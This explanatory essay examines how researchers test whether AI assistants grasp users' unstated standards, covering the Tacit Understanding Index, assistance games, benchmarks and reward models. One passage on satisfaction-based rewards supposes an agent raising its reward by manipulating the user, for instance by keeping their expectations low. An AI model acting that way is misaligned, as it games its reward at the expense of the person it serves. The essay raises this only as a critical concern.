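# Testing whether an AI partner grasps a person's unstated standards of judgement

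## What the tests try to measure

People judge drafts, plans and other people by standards they seldom state and often could not state if asked. An assistant that runs on a large language model (a program that learned to produce text from a very large body of writing) can do well on a task by every visible measure and still miss such a standard. A small field of research tries to test whether a model shares or grasps these unstated standards.

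Suppose a manager drafts a letter rejecting a job applicant and tells two AI assistants only that it "feels too cold". One assistant returns a letter with a friendlier greeting, softer adjectives and good wishes for the future. The other barely changes the tone but adds a sentence about the applicant's portfolio. The manager disliked her draft because it could have gone to anybody, and only the sentence about the portfolio fixes that. A grader with a checklist for grammar, courtesy and warmth would pass both letters and might well score the first higher.

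The complaint about coldness comes from Li, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TUX*, who list it beside "this seems trustworthy" and "this does not fit my style" as remarks that a collaborator has to interpret with little information. Such remarks draw on both an evaluative standard and a representational prior, which are easily confused. An evaluative standard is what a person uses to judge something good, fitting, cold or risky, whether or not they could put it into words. The manager's standard is that a rejection should show that somebody read the application. A representational prior is how a person organises a concept before receiving any instruction. On a scale from calm to crowded, someone who grew up beside an empty northern coast may place "beach" near calm, while someone who knows beaches from August resorts places it near crowded. These placements describe beaches without judging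 them, so two people can agree that beaches are crowded and disagree about whether that is a reason to go.

Tacit understanding is alignment with another person's standards and framings without communication, shared reward or feedback. Li and colleagues define it only in terms of priors, although coldness, trustworthiness and style are clearly matters of evaluation.

### What remains without the usual supports

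Ordinary evaluations of an assistant rely on a stated objective, a communication channel, a reward and feedback. Any one of these could have produced a good letter for the manager. She could have stated the objective by asking for a detail specific to the applicant. The assistant could have used the channel to ask what she meant by "cold". Developers could have used thousands of user ratings as a reward to train it to put personal details into every letter of this kind. Or she could have given feedback by rejecting three versions and accepting the fourth. In each case, the good letter would not show whether the assistant understood her complaint when she made it. Li and colleagues raise this problem with existing tests of cooperation between people and AI, in which a high score may come from heuristics that suit the task, conversational signals or pursuit of a visible payoff.

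Without the four supports, researchers can observe little. They can still have two parties judge the same material separately, without seeing each other's answers, and measure how far apart the judgements are. The Tacit Understanding Index (TUX) of Li and colleagues uses this approach to score how close a person's answers come to a model's.

The stripped-down test gives no credit to an assistant that would have asked one good question, though in the manager's case that question would have settled the matter in seconds. The test isolates the starting point that an assistant brings to an exchange. Li and colleagues think this starting point matters most in work without a specific objective, such as creative brainstorming, aesthetic judgement, personal advice and companionship.

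### Placing a cue between two anchors

The format of their test comes from *Wavelength*, a party game designed by Alex Hague, Justin Vickers and Wolfgang Warsch and released by CMYK Games as a board game in 2019. Each round has a spectrum between two opposites, such as hot and cold, with a target at a random point along it. One player, the Psychic, sees the target and gives a single clue. The teammates discuss the clue and turn a dial to where they think the target is. They score more points the closer the dial is to the target. Two teams compete in the board game, while all players are on the same side in the later app.

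In Li and colleagues' illustration, the target lies towards the hot end and the Psychic offers "fresh coffee". Besides knowing that coffee is hot, the Psychic has to judge that the others would place it at that particular distance from the end. "The surface of the sun" would be too hot. Players do well when they have a similar sense of how examples spread along a scale.

Wavelength has all four supports in miniature: an aim, a one-clue channel, points and a reveal. Li and colleagues use a reduced version in which nobody gives a clue or learns a result. The researchers write 22 items, each a cue with two opposite anchors, such as "beach" between calm and crowded or "bungee jumping" between stressful and thrilling. Each person works alone and places about 12 of the cues on average, including a core of six that nearly everyone receives. Unlike a clue, which is one player's attempt to lead others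 to a point they cannot see, a cue carries no message and is the same for everyone who places it. Some AI researchers keep the clue. In a paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume of workshop papers (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Katelyn Morrison and colleagues propose Wavelength as a testbed for mutual theory of mind, the picture that each of two partners forms of the other's mind.

Psychologists were placing concepts between opposites long before the game existed. *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), by Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum, set out the semantic differential, in which a person rates a concept on a series of seven-step scales between opposed adjectives, such as good and bad, strong and weak, or active and passive. The distance between two sets of ratings is D = √(Σd²), where d is the difference between them on one scale. Osgood and his colleagues mainly sought the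 dimensions of meaning that people share, and they found three that recurred, which they named evaluation, potency and activity. Tests of tacit understanding instead use the same kind of rating to compare one person with one partner.

Evaluation was the strongest of Osgood's dimensions, which makes it harder to test priors and standards separately. If people's sense of whether something is good or bad affects their ratings on scales that mention neither, where someone places "beach" between calm and crowded may partly reflect whether they like beaches. Careful choice of items can reduce this overlap but probably cannot remove it.

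### Three theories behind the tests

Li and colleagues build on three accounts of how people understand each other when they say little. In all three, understanding requires more than matching answers.

Common ground is the oldest of the three ideas in the study of conversation; the philosopher Paul Grice used the term in lectures in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991) defines it as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. When Alan complains to Barbara about "my dogs", they have to reach the mutual belief that he means his feet, through a process that Clark and Brennan call grounding. The speaker says something, and the listener gives evidence of having understood it by nodding, continuing to pay attention or making a sensible reply. The process is complete when both believe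 that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes". On this account, the assistant's revised letter is evidence of how it understood the manager's complaint, and if the assistant misunderstood, she can correct it in her next sentence.

A test without communication can measure only what the two sides hold before they start, and even a perfect match there is not yet common ground. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy each believe that they are meeting at noon, but the belief becomes common only when it is mutual. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, a paper in Discourse Processes, argues that to demonstrate an effect of common ground, an experiment has to hold the information constant and vary only whether that information is common. By that rule, a person and a model that both place "beach" near "crowded" have shown only that they have similar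 information about beaches.

The theory of shared reality is about a feeling. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021), in *Shared Reality*, define it as the perceived commonality of feelings or beliefs about something, and trace it to two motives, the wish to connect with other people and the wish to understand the world. An earlier statement of the theory, by Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), in *Shared Reality*, sets four conditions:

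- what people have in common must be inner states, such as beliefs, feelings or standards, and not just behaviour;
- the inner states must be about some object;
- the right motives must have produced the commonality;
- the people concerned must experience a successful connection.

Echterhoff and colleagues distinguish the experience of sharing a view from a consensus that only an outside observer can see, in which people hold the same view without knowing it. Comparing independent placements measures the consensus that an observer sees.

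Higgins and colleagues describe an experiment that closely resembles a placement test. Romantic couples separately and silently rated things they saw, touched and tasted, and the researchers told them that a computer program would work out how much their experiences overlapped. There was no such program, and the researchers gave couples a high or low result at random. Among couples who had started with a strong sense of shared reality, those with the low result afterwards did more to reaffirm that sense, such as finishing each other's ideas and making inside jokes more often. People actively maintain the sense of being alike, and an overlap score does not measure it, so a model could match someone's placements closely and still strike that person as alien.

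The third source is tacit coordination. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) considers a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each has to choose the place that both will expect both to choose, rather than the place either would prefer. Such a place is a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people who cannot communicate to converge on it. The American Economic Association recounts that many of Schelling's students, when asked how they would meet a stranger in New York, chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon.

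Coordination of this kind needs no communication, but both sides must know that they share an aim. It can also pull people away from their own views. Someone who thinks of beaches as calm may have a better chance of matching a stranger by answering "crowded". An instruction to match can therefore produce a different answer from an instruction to judge, and that answer is weaker evidence of the person's own standards.

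### Sharing a standard, knowing it and acting on it

Three colleagues might have helped the manager with her letter. One shares her standard and would have found the draft impersonal without being told. Another thinks that personal remarks have no place in a rejection, but knows her standard and can predict what she will object to. A third follows an office template with a compulsory line about the application, and so meets her standard without sharing it or knowing that she has it.

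Psychologists have good reasons to distinguish between understanding a view, sharing it and acting on it. Echterhoff and colleagues observe that a company executive can take the perspective of an employee who wants a strike without coming to favour the strike, and that taking that perspective may even harden the executive's own position. People also sometimes comply with a norm while privately disliking the behaviour it requires (Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, 2024).

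A 2008 experiment recounted by Higgins and colleagues shows that visible behaviour can badly mislead an observer. In this type of study, participants read about a man named Michael who rarely changes his mind, even when it might be better if he did, and who could be called persistent or stubborn. They then describe him, without giving his name, to someone who they believe likes or dislikes him. Most people slant the description to suit the listener, and their later memory of the original text is slanted the same way. In the 2008 version, the researchers offered some participants money for suiting the listener and told others to exaggerate for their own amusement. Both groups slanted their descriptions more than participants with the ordinary aim of communicating, but their memories did not shift. An observer who saw only the descriptions would have ranked the paid participants among the best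 aligned, and only the memory test showed that they had not taken on the listener's view.

Researchers can observe counterparts to sharing, knowing and acting on a standard in a language model without settling whether the model has inner states. The counterpart to sharing is the answer the model gives when the prompt mentions nobody else. For knowing, it is the answer the model gives when asked what a particular person would say, and for acting, it is work that the person then accepts or rejects. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Users also don't always need an assistant to share their standard. To write a single letter, the assistant only has to act on the standard, but for a new kind of task it has to know the standard well enough to extend it. An assistant that knows a manager's standard without sharing it may give the manager a better second opinion.

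Researchers have taken five views of what a test should measure. The most conventional is that task success and reward are enough, and that a separate test of unstated standards adds nothing. Other researchers would measure alignment by agreement between independent judgements, by coordination without communication, by the ability to infer a person's meaning from one clue, or by the ability to predict a particular person's answers. They disagree about how much of a standard is personal and how much is common to nearly everyone, whether a person's standard can be written down, and whether alignment on a test also appears in the collaboration.

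## The view that task success and reward are enough

A manager who wants good rejection letters can read each draft an assistant writes and either send it or return it. If she keeps sending the drafts, then on this view the assistant has learned what matters to her, and nobody needs to ask what else it understands. The reward is any number that rises when the work succeeds, such as a point for each letter sent, a thumbs-up or the final score of a game.

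The view includes a good argument against separate tests of unstated standards. If a test's scores predict whose work people accept, counting acceptances measures the same thing more directly. If they don't, it is hard to see why a user should care about them. It also doesn't matter that people often cannot state their standards. The manager's standard determines what she sends whether or not she can describe it, so her decisions may reveal information she could not have given in an interview.

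### Serving an objective the helper never sees

Mathematical work also supports this view. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive rewards from the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at first. Researchers now call such set-ups assistance games. The hidden part can be anything that encodes the goal. In a coding task, for example, *AssistanceZero* (2025) suggests it could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

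Versions of the game differ in how much the assistant sees. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant sees the human's action, responds, and then sees the reward the two actions earned together. It cannot work out what another response would have earned, because that depends on a preference it never sees. In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (2026), Isa, Burden and Ratliff prove that an assistant can reach the best joint behaviour even when it sees only the other party's actions and not the reward.

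*A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, shows how this is possible. In its simplest game, a person chooses a number h, a machine chooses a number m, and the person wants to keep the cost c = ½h² + ½m² as low as possible. The cost is lowest at h = 0 and m = 0, but the machine does not have this information. Suppose its current estimates are 0 for the person's best action and 0.6 for its own. The machine runs two trials.

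1. The machine holds m at 0.6 whatever the person does. The person can only reduce the other half of the cost, and settles at h = 0. The machine keeps 0 as its guess for h.
2. The machine ties its action to the person's, with m = h + 0.6. By moving h below zero, the person can now pull m down, at the price of a larger h. The cost is lowest at h = −0.3, which brings m to 0.3. The machine takes 0.3 as its new guess for m.

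The next round brings the guess to 0.15, and after ten rounds it is below 0.001. The machine never estimates the cost function. It lets the person make an adjustment and records what they choose. At the true optimum the person has no reason to adjust anything, so the guess stays where it is.

The 2026 algorithm extends this to more general costs and to partners that are still learning. In a poster on the work, Isa (2026) describes it as two loops. In the outer loop, the helper picks one lever L at random from a list and commits to the rule u = u₀ + νL(x − x₀), where x is the partner's action, u is the helper's, x₀ and u₀ are where the last round ended, and ν sets how strongly the helper responds. In the inner loop, the partner spends T steps lowering its own cost by whatever method it likes. The place where it ends up is the start of the next round. After k rounds,

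E[f(z_k) − f*] ≤ ρᵏ (f(z₀) − f*), with 0 < ρ < 1,

where f is the hidden cost, z_k is the pair of actions, f* is the lowest possible cost and E stands for an average, since the helper picks its levers at random. Each round therefore shrinks the bound on the average excess cost by the same factor. With a partner whose behaviour is noisy, the bound falls only as far as a noise floor, which rises if the helper responds too strongly.

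The proof assumes that the cost function's slope changes gradually and stays steep wherever the cost is well above its minimum. The second assumption, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, rules out points above the minimum where the partner might settle. The poster adds a third, subspace alignment, which roughly means that what the helper controls must give access to directions in which the cost can fall.

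People behave as the mathematics requires, at least in a simple game. In the 2025 experiments, participants moved a computer mouse to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible, with its radius as the cost. Eighty people played the one-dimensional game, ten for each of eight starting guesses, and three groups of 20 each played a version with more dimensions. In all four versions, the machine's guesses approached the optimum within ten rounds. The 2026 paper adds a simulated task in which the machine and its partner, a learning program, balance a pole on a moving cart.

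In these games, the helper learns from repeated interaction. It has no stated objective, message or reward, but each trial tests where the person goes when the helper's part moves with theirs in a particular way. In the one-dimensional game, the machine runs 20 ten-second trials. For an assistant to learn from the manager this way, she would have to react to many drafts, with a consistent sense of which changes were improvements. The experimenters also chose the cost function themselves and displayed it on the screen, which Isa and colleagues call a key limitation of the 2025 work. The coldness of a letter can't be displayed as the size of a circle.

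The helper also learns little about the person's standard. Two very different standards would lead it to the same action if both rated that action best, so its success does not show which one the person holds. If the task changes, the helper has to start again. It can act in line with the person's standard without knowing what that standard is, which is fine for an exoskeleton adjusting to one person's walk but less so for an assistant that has to apply the standard to a new kind of document.

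### What collaboration benchmarks score

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, mostly adopt the view without arguing for it. *Your Co-Workers Matter* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes CoBlock, in which two agents build a structure out of coloured blocks. Each knows only its own part of the plan and may lack blocks that the other has. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark in which a helper follows a simulated partner, works out which objects the partner wants, and helps carry them to a goal. The partner may be a child or use a wheelchair. The scores from both tests are out of date, since they used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the designs are still instructive.

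*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes two games that bear on cooperation. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to play the cards in the right order. In Diplomacy, they negotiate, form alliances and betray each other for territory. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) also covers mixed motives like those in Diplomacy.

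| Test | Objective | Communication | What earns a score | Feedback during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBlock | Own part stated, partner's part private | Free messages | Completion, number of steps, balance of work | The growing structure and the partner's replies |
| Constrained Human-AI Cooperation | Partner's targets hidden | None | Share of target objects delivered | Sight of the partner's actions |
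| Hanabi in SPIN-Bench | Stated by the rules | Implicit, through play | Final score | State and history of the game |
| Diplomacy in SPIN-Bench | Stated by the rules | Free messages | Outcome, correct orders, rated negotiation | State of the game and messages |

Constrained Human-AI Cooperation removes the most supports, but its designers still fixed the right answer in advance by listing the target objects. An unstated standard has no such list, or at least nobody has written one yet.

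The designers themselves measure more than success. Wu and colleagues measure how evenly the two agents share the work. Yao and colleagues use a language model to check the Diplomacy messages for six features, including signs that a player took another's perspective. Du and colleagues report how many of the objects a helper moved were ones the partner wanted, which shows how much information a success rate can leave out.

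### Two partners with the same score

In the shopping task of Du and colleagues, a partner walking a bicycle buys goods along a street while keeping an eye on a child. The main score is the share of target objects that the partner and helper deliver. It was 49% with a helper that followed rules written by experts and 50% with one that used GPT-4o and images of the scene. Yet the partner wanted 72% of what the GPT-4o helper moved, against 44% for the rule-based helper. A helper can also score well by moving many objects, even if few of them are wanted. In a task with obstacles between rooms, the rule-based helper scored 44%, ahead of the other non-oracle helpers, although the partner wanted only 17% of what it moved.

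That benchmark could reveal the difference because it included the partner's list. When a standard is unstated, the difference may stay hidden. Suppose two assistants write rejection letters for the manager, who is hiring a designer, and earn one point for each letter she sends. The first has learned the rule "mention the portfolio", while the second has learned that the letter should show that somebody read the application. All 50 applicants sent portfolios, so both assistants mention them, the manager sends every letter, and each assistant earns 50 points. More letters of the same kind won't distinguish the assistants, and neither will more training, since both already earn every available point.

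Next month she hires a bookkeeper, and 40 people apply without portfolios. The first assistant has no portfolios to mention, so it writes 40 generic letters. The second mentions one applicant's years with a charity and another's move from teaching. If she sends only the second assistant's letters, the first assistant's score over both months is 50 and the second's is 90.

A defender of reward can fairly answer that the test should have included bookkeepers. But somebody has to think of a case in which the two rules give different results, and that is much easier for a person who already knows the manager's standard. Drawing tasks at random from a wide range would help, and would presumably include some bookkeepers, but a rare kind of task would barely change the average.

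Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026) argue in *Alignment-Process-Outcome* that a team in close agreement may settle too early on a mediocre solution, while a team that begins with misunderstandings may explore more and find a better one. They offer no data, but if they are right, poor results, like good ones, are weak evidence of whether the AI has grasped the person's standards.

### The effort behind a good result

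When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly in CoBlock, their human partners often took on more of the work. People found and fixed the model's mistakes in 13% of the tasks where one partner needed the other's blocks. A task still counted as a success if the structure was completed.

Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, measure this hidden effort in open-ended work. They use sessions from an existing collection in which people worked with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash: 112 on planning a trip, 69 on analysing tables and 47 on writing up related research. The main analysis keeps the 184 that ended in a finished product. They also add 42 new sessions in which people used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a dataset and draw a chart. A language model scored each product against a rubric for its task, and its scores correlated reasonably well with those of two of the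 researchers (0.68 on the older sessions and 0.74 on the new ones).

A session's effort, C, is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It equals the number of tokens the user wrote plus half the number the assistant wrote, since reading is usually quicker than writing. Productivity is z(Q) − z(C), where Q is the session's quality and z converts each value to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average for that task.

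The highest-quality trip-planning sessions took between 854 and 60,324 tokens, a difference of about 70 times. If the user in the longest session spent that text explaining what kind of trip she liked, she is largely responsible for the quality of the itinerary.

She may, however, have been enjoying herself. Longer sessions correlated with better research write-ups (+0.55) and worse charts (−0.48). A token count doesn't show whether a user was correcting a misunderstanding or exploring. The pattern of the conversations helps a little. In the most productive quarter of sessions, 44% of the assistant's turns contained a probing question, against 27% in the least productive quarter. Both groups had about 1.8 such questions per session, but the productive sessions were shorter and the questions tended to come early. Users in the least productive quarter also made nearly four times as many repairs.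 These are correlations, as Imai and colleagues point out, and an easy task could produce both the early questions and the quick finish.

Asking users how it went does not recover the missing information. Among sessions of similar quality, users were somewhat less satisfied with costly ones (−0.24). But in the chart task they were more confident in their results after a costly session (+0.41), and their ratings of the product itself hardly changed with cost. The analysis bears more directly on unstated standards where it compares users' own ratings of the outcome with the rubric scores, which had a correlation of just +0.14. The ratings may be noisy, or users may have cared about things the rubric left out, and the study cannot show which. But a score that correlates so weakly with users' own ratings is a poor basis for saying that an assistant has learned what matters to them.

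### Rewards that fit the crowd

Developers rarely have one person's verdict on every answer. They collect choices between pairs of answers from many people and train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, to predict those choices. They then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. The usual training method makes the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

as small as possible, where r is the score and σ turns a difference between scores into a probability. There is one r for everybody.

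Suppose that 70 out of 100 users prefer a detailed reply and 30 prefer a short one. The loss is smallest when σ equals 0.7, which puts the detailed reply about 0.85 points ahead. That gap accurately describes the group as a whole, but an assistant that always chooses the higher-scoring reply will write the detailed one every time and repeatedly fail the same 30 users.

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, examined 10,794 choices on creative and everyday requests from LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Users had picked a winner in 78.8% of cases. When two other people reread a sample of 50, they found both answers acceptable more than 92% of the time, so the choices mostly reflected taste. The study then tested how well seven reward models predicted these choices. The models scored between 59.0%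 and 84.1% on a benchmark that mainly tests correctness, but between 60.0% and 68.7% on matters of taste. A model that scored much higher on correctness was sometimes no better at predicting taste.

The researchers also looked for a general rule that would explain which answers users chose. They had GPT-4o write criteria that would favour each answer in a pair, then sorted all the criteria into two groups by similarity. The groups had almost no relation to which answers had won. Some users chose an answer for qualities, such as length and detail, that led others to reject it.

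Spelling out the criteria helped, but the models still leaned towards the majority's preferences. In one of the tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer 95.1% of the time when the criteria favoured the answer the user had actually chosen, and 83.3% when they favoured the other. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 95.7% and 89.3%. Jia and colleagues conclude that such models have absorbed majority preferences and drift back to them even when told to judge by something else. They trained a much smaller model to take criteria as an input, and the gap disappeared (97.0% and 97.5%). With this model as the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from last of 12 models in the default ranking to first in the ranking for people who want concise answers, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from first to last.

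These results establish that people's tastes conflict, but they are weaker evidence about any one person's taste. Jia and colleagues do not track individual users across choices, so a firm personal standard looks the same in their data as a passing mood. GPT-4o also wrote the criteria after reading both answers, so a high score may partly reflect how easily a model can match criteria to the answer they were based on.

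### What a better reward would need

Defenders of the view can accept all of this and blame the particular rewards. They can argue that any fault a critic finds can be fixed by adding a term to the reward. The shallow rule would score lower if the test included bookkeepers. The long struggle over an itinerary would no longer count as a success if the reward subtracted the time and effort spent on the conversation. A reward model given the user's own criteria would stop favouring the majority's.

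The reply is strong, and it may be enough for standards that people can state. But the manager can only say "too cold", and a reward model that interpreted this literally would probably favour the friendlier letter. Conditioning on criteria reintroduces a stated objective, so it still doesn't capture the unstated part of a standard.

*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward with two components, one for progress on the task and one for the person's satisfaction, which the agent has to estimate from signs such as speech, expression and posture. The person's unstated standards would count through their effect on satisfaction. An agent with this reward might work more slowly for a while to win back a user's trust, but it can also raise its reward by changing the person. In the paper's example, an agent may exceed low expectations to create a pleasant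 surprise, and the obvious next step is to keep expectations low. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can improve someone's state of mind can use the same means to worsen it. They argue that modelling this influence openly at least allows designers to build safeguards.

Influence of this sort also weakens the mathematical case. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* assumes that the person's preferences do not react to earlier rounds, and proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when they do. Its guarantee therefore does not cover a manager whose idea of a good letter shifts with every draft she reads, or anyone whose satisfaction the agent is steering.

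For reward to be enough, developers would need one that tracks a single person across many kinds of task, including kinds where plausible rules would give different verdicts. It would have to penalize the assistant for needing corrections, but not for useful exploration. It would also have to count what the assistant gets right before any feedback, for instance through the share of first drafts that a new user accepts unchanged. That share is easy to collect and comes close to measuring tacit understanding, although an assistant could score well just by producing what most people like.

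They would also need a way to find out whether the new reward had captured the person's standard. A rise in acceptances cannot show this if the assistant has been shaping what the person accepts. The test has to compare judgements the person makes without the assistant's help with the assistant's separate judgements of the same material.

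## The view that alignment is agreement between independent judgements

On this view, a person and a model are aligned to the extent that they give similar answers when they judge the same material separately. The Tacit Understanding Index (TUX) rests on this idea. Neither side can copy the other, and neither has messages to respond to or a payoff to pursue, so any agreement must come from something each brought to the test. Li and colleagues take this to be a similar way of framing things.

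If agreement depends on what people are like, a person should agree more with an agent whose personality and way of making decisions resemble their own than with an agent picked at random. The study, from May 2026, mainly tested this prediction.

### 241 people and 200 invented ones

Li and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded anyone who failed one of three attention checks or spent less than three minutes on the placements. That left 241 people, all US nationals, with an average age of 38. The median session took 12 minutes.

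Participants first rated from 1 to 5 how well short statements described them. Ten statements covered the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), with only two for each trait. Others measured narcissism, cognitive empathy (working out what other people feel) and rational ability (how good people think they are at careful reasoning). The rest covered how participants make decisions, such as by logic, intuition or consulting others.

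They then placed each cue by moving a slider between −100 and +100, and rated their confidence in the placement from 1 to 5. The six core items were:

- a coworker takes credit for your idea (confront them directly, or let it go to avoid tension);
- a large party (leave early and rest, or stay late and meet people);
- planning a weekend trip (detailed itinerary, or go with the flow);
- quitting a stable job for a new startup (uncomfortable, or excited);
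- bungee jumping (stressful, or thrilling);
- beach (calm, or crowded).

The other 16 items range from "smartphone" between useful and harmful to "genius" between lucky and hardworking.

The other side consisted of 200 profile-conditioned agents, which are language models that answer in character from a prompt describing a person's background and memories. Each fictional person started as a short record with a name, age, town, education, job status and family background. The agent then made up answers to 45 interview questions, from "Tell me the story of your life" to what it valued most, and each question and answer became an entry in its memory. Before every placement, a program looked up the entries most relevant to the item and added them to the prompt. The model then wrote out its reasoning and a number. The agents also completed the survey, which gave them trait scores on the same scales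 as the humans.

The interview covered subjects such as family, health, religion, money, work and plans for the future, so an agent that had to place bungee jumping would seldom have had a relevant memory. The model probably had to rely on its associations with that type of person, or with bungee jumping in general.

Li and colleagues ran the same 200 profiles on four language models: Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Nemo and Llama-3.1-8B. These have between 7 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), making them small compared with the models behind the main commercial assistants. Li and colleagues caution that their findings apply to agents built this way and may not extend to AI systems in general.

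The researchers also gave the agents the same items more than once, since an agent that changes its answer each time has no stable view to compare with anyone's. Qwen3-14B had a consistency score of 0.72, which means roughly that 72% of the variation in answers came from lasting differences between agents and the rest from changes between attempts. The other three models scored between 0.35 and 0.48, so most of their variation came from changes between attempts. This was one reason Li and colleagues made Qwen3-14B their main model.

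### From placements to a score

To calculate TUX, the researchers first convert each slider position to a number between 0 and 1, so that −100 becomes 0 and +100 becomes 1. Then

TUX = (1/n) Σ (1 − |hⱼ − aⱼ|),

where hⱼ is the human's placement on item j, aⱼ is the agent's, and n is the number of items that the human answered. Suppose a woman and an agent place three of the core items like this:

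| Item | Woman | Agent | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach (calm 0, crowded 1) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Bungee jumping (stressful 0, thrilling 1) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Weekend trip (itinerary 0, go with the flow 1) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Their TUX is (0.80 + 0.55 + 0.85)/3, or about 0.73. On bungee jumping they fall on opposite sides of the middle but still score 0.55.

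A second agent matches her exactly on the beach and on bungee jumping but places the weekend trip at 0.90. Its similarities are 1, 1 and 0.20, so its TUX is also about 0.73. She wants a detailed itinerary and this agent would rather improvise, so it is the worse choice for planning her weekend, but an average over items doesn't show that.

### What matching by personality gained

For each human, Li and colleagues found the agent with the most similar scores on eight traits: the Big Five, cognitive empathy, rational ability and narcissism. They compared that agent's TUX with the average TUX of all the agents for the same human. They call this average a random baseline because it is the expected score of a randomly chosen agent, though that agent's answers still come from a language model playing a character.

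On the core items, the matched Qwen3-14B agents scored 0.6670 on average, against 0.6507 for the whole pool. The gap of 0.0163 is about 3 points on the 200-point slider, since a matched agent's answer was typically 67 points from the human's answer and an arbitrary agent's was 70. The effect size, which is the average gap divided by its standard deviation across people, was 0.27. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about six people in ten were closer to their matched agent than to the pool.

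| Model | Matched agent | Pool average | Gap, core items | Gap, all items answered | R², core items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.6670 | 0.6507 | 0.0163 | 0.0122 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6739 | 0.6618 | 0.0121 | 0.0106 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.6504 | 0.6410 | 0.0094 | 0.0056 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6400 | 0.6357 | 0.0044 | 0.0030 | 0.25 |

On the core items, the gaps for all four models are statistically significant at the 5% level. On the full set of items that people answered, only the gaps for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B are significant. Li and colleagues chose Qwen3-14B as the main model partly because of the size of its gap, and picking the best of four models somewhat inflates the headline figure. The average gap across the four models is 0.0106, or about 2 slider points. The Qwen3-14B result is too strong for that selection alone to account for it, so there probably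 is an effect, though a smaller one than the headline figure suggests.

The gain from matching agents to people by personality is also small compared with the difference between models. On all the items answered, an arbitrary Llama-3.1-8B agent had a TUX of 0.6776, higher than the 0.6699 of a Qwen3-14B agent matched to the person by personality.

The last column of the table comes from a second analysis, in which the researchers tried to predict the TUX of every pair of human and agent. They started with one overall distance between the two sets of traits, then used a separate gap for each trait, then added gaps in decision-making style, and then the human's average confidence on the core items. For Qwen3-14B on the core items, R², the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for, rose from 0.07 at the first step to 0.19 at the last. Li and colleagues read the rise as evidence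 that TUX is more than noise, since more information about people explains more of it.

A rising R² is weak evidence for this, because adding predictors to such a model cannot lower it. The paper also reports predictions for people whose data were not used to fit the model, which are more informative. With scores on all the items answered, the correlation between predicted and actual TUX was 0.24, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.35 over the four steps. These correlations are clearly above zero, so TUX is more than noise. But the questions on decision-making did not improve predictions for new people, and most of the improvement came from adding confidence.

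Confidence had the largest weight of any predictor, and the weight was negative (−0.27), meaning that the agents agreed less with people who were surer of their placements. Li and colleagues found that confident people tended to place cues nearer the ends of the scale or in unusual positions, where few agents placed them. This is a problem for a measure of tacit understanding, because an assistant most needs to grasp the standards of people like the manager who is certain that her letter is cold, and on this evidence the agents would match them worst. However, the result might reflect how people use sliders more than what their standards are, if some people drag every slider further than others do.

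### What a score of 0.667 is worth

A TUX of 0.667 sounds like two-thirds of full understanding. Suppose instead that a human and an agent both answer at random, with every point on the scale equally likely. If the agent answers a, the human's answer lies to the left of it with probability a, at an average distance of a/2, and to the right with probability 1 − a, at an average distance of (1 − a)/2. The expected distance is

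D(a) = a²/2 + (1 − a)²/2.

a² and (1 − a)² each average 1/3 over all values of a between 0 and 1. The expected distance between two random answers is therefore 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, which makes the expected TUX 0.667. The matched Qwen3-14B agents scored 0.6670.

An agent that ignores the items and leaves every slider in the middle would do better. With a = 0.5, the expected distance is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, and the TUX is 0.75.

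People do not spread their answers evenly along a scale, so neither figure is the right baseline for this study. If half the participants had put bungee jumping at 0 and the other half at 1, any fixed answer would have scored 0.5 on that item, and an agent that scored 0.667 would have had some idea of which participants gave which answer. If everybody had stayed within 0.1 of the middle, an agent that never moved the slider would have scored above 0.9, and 0.667 would be a poor result. However people answer, leaving the slider in the middle scores at least as well as guessing at random does on average. Against a human who is a distance d from the middle, the midpoint scores 1 − d and a random guess scores 0.75 − d² on average. The difference is (0.5 − d)², which is never negative.

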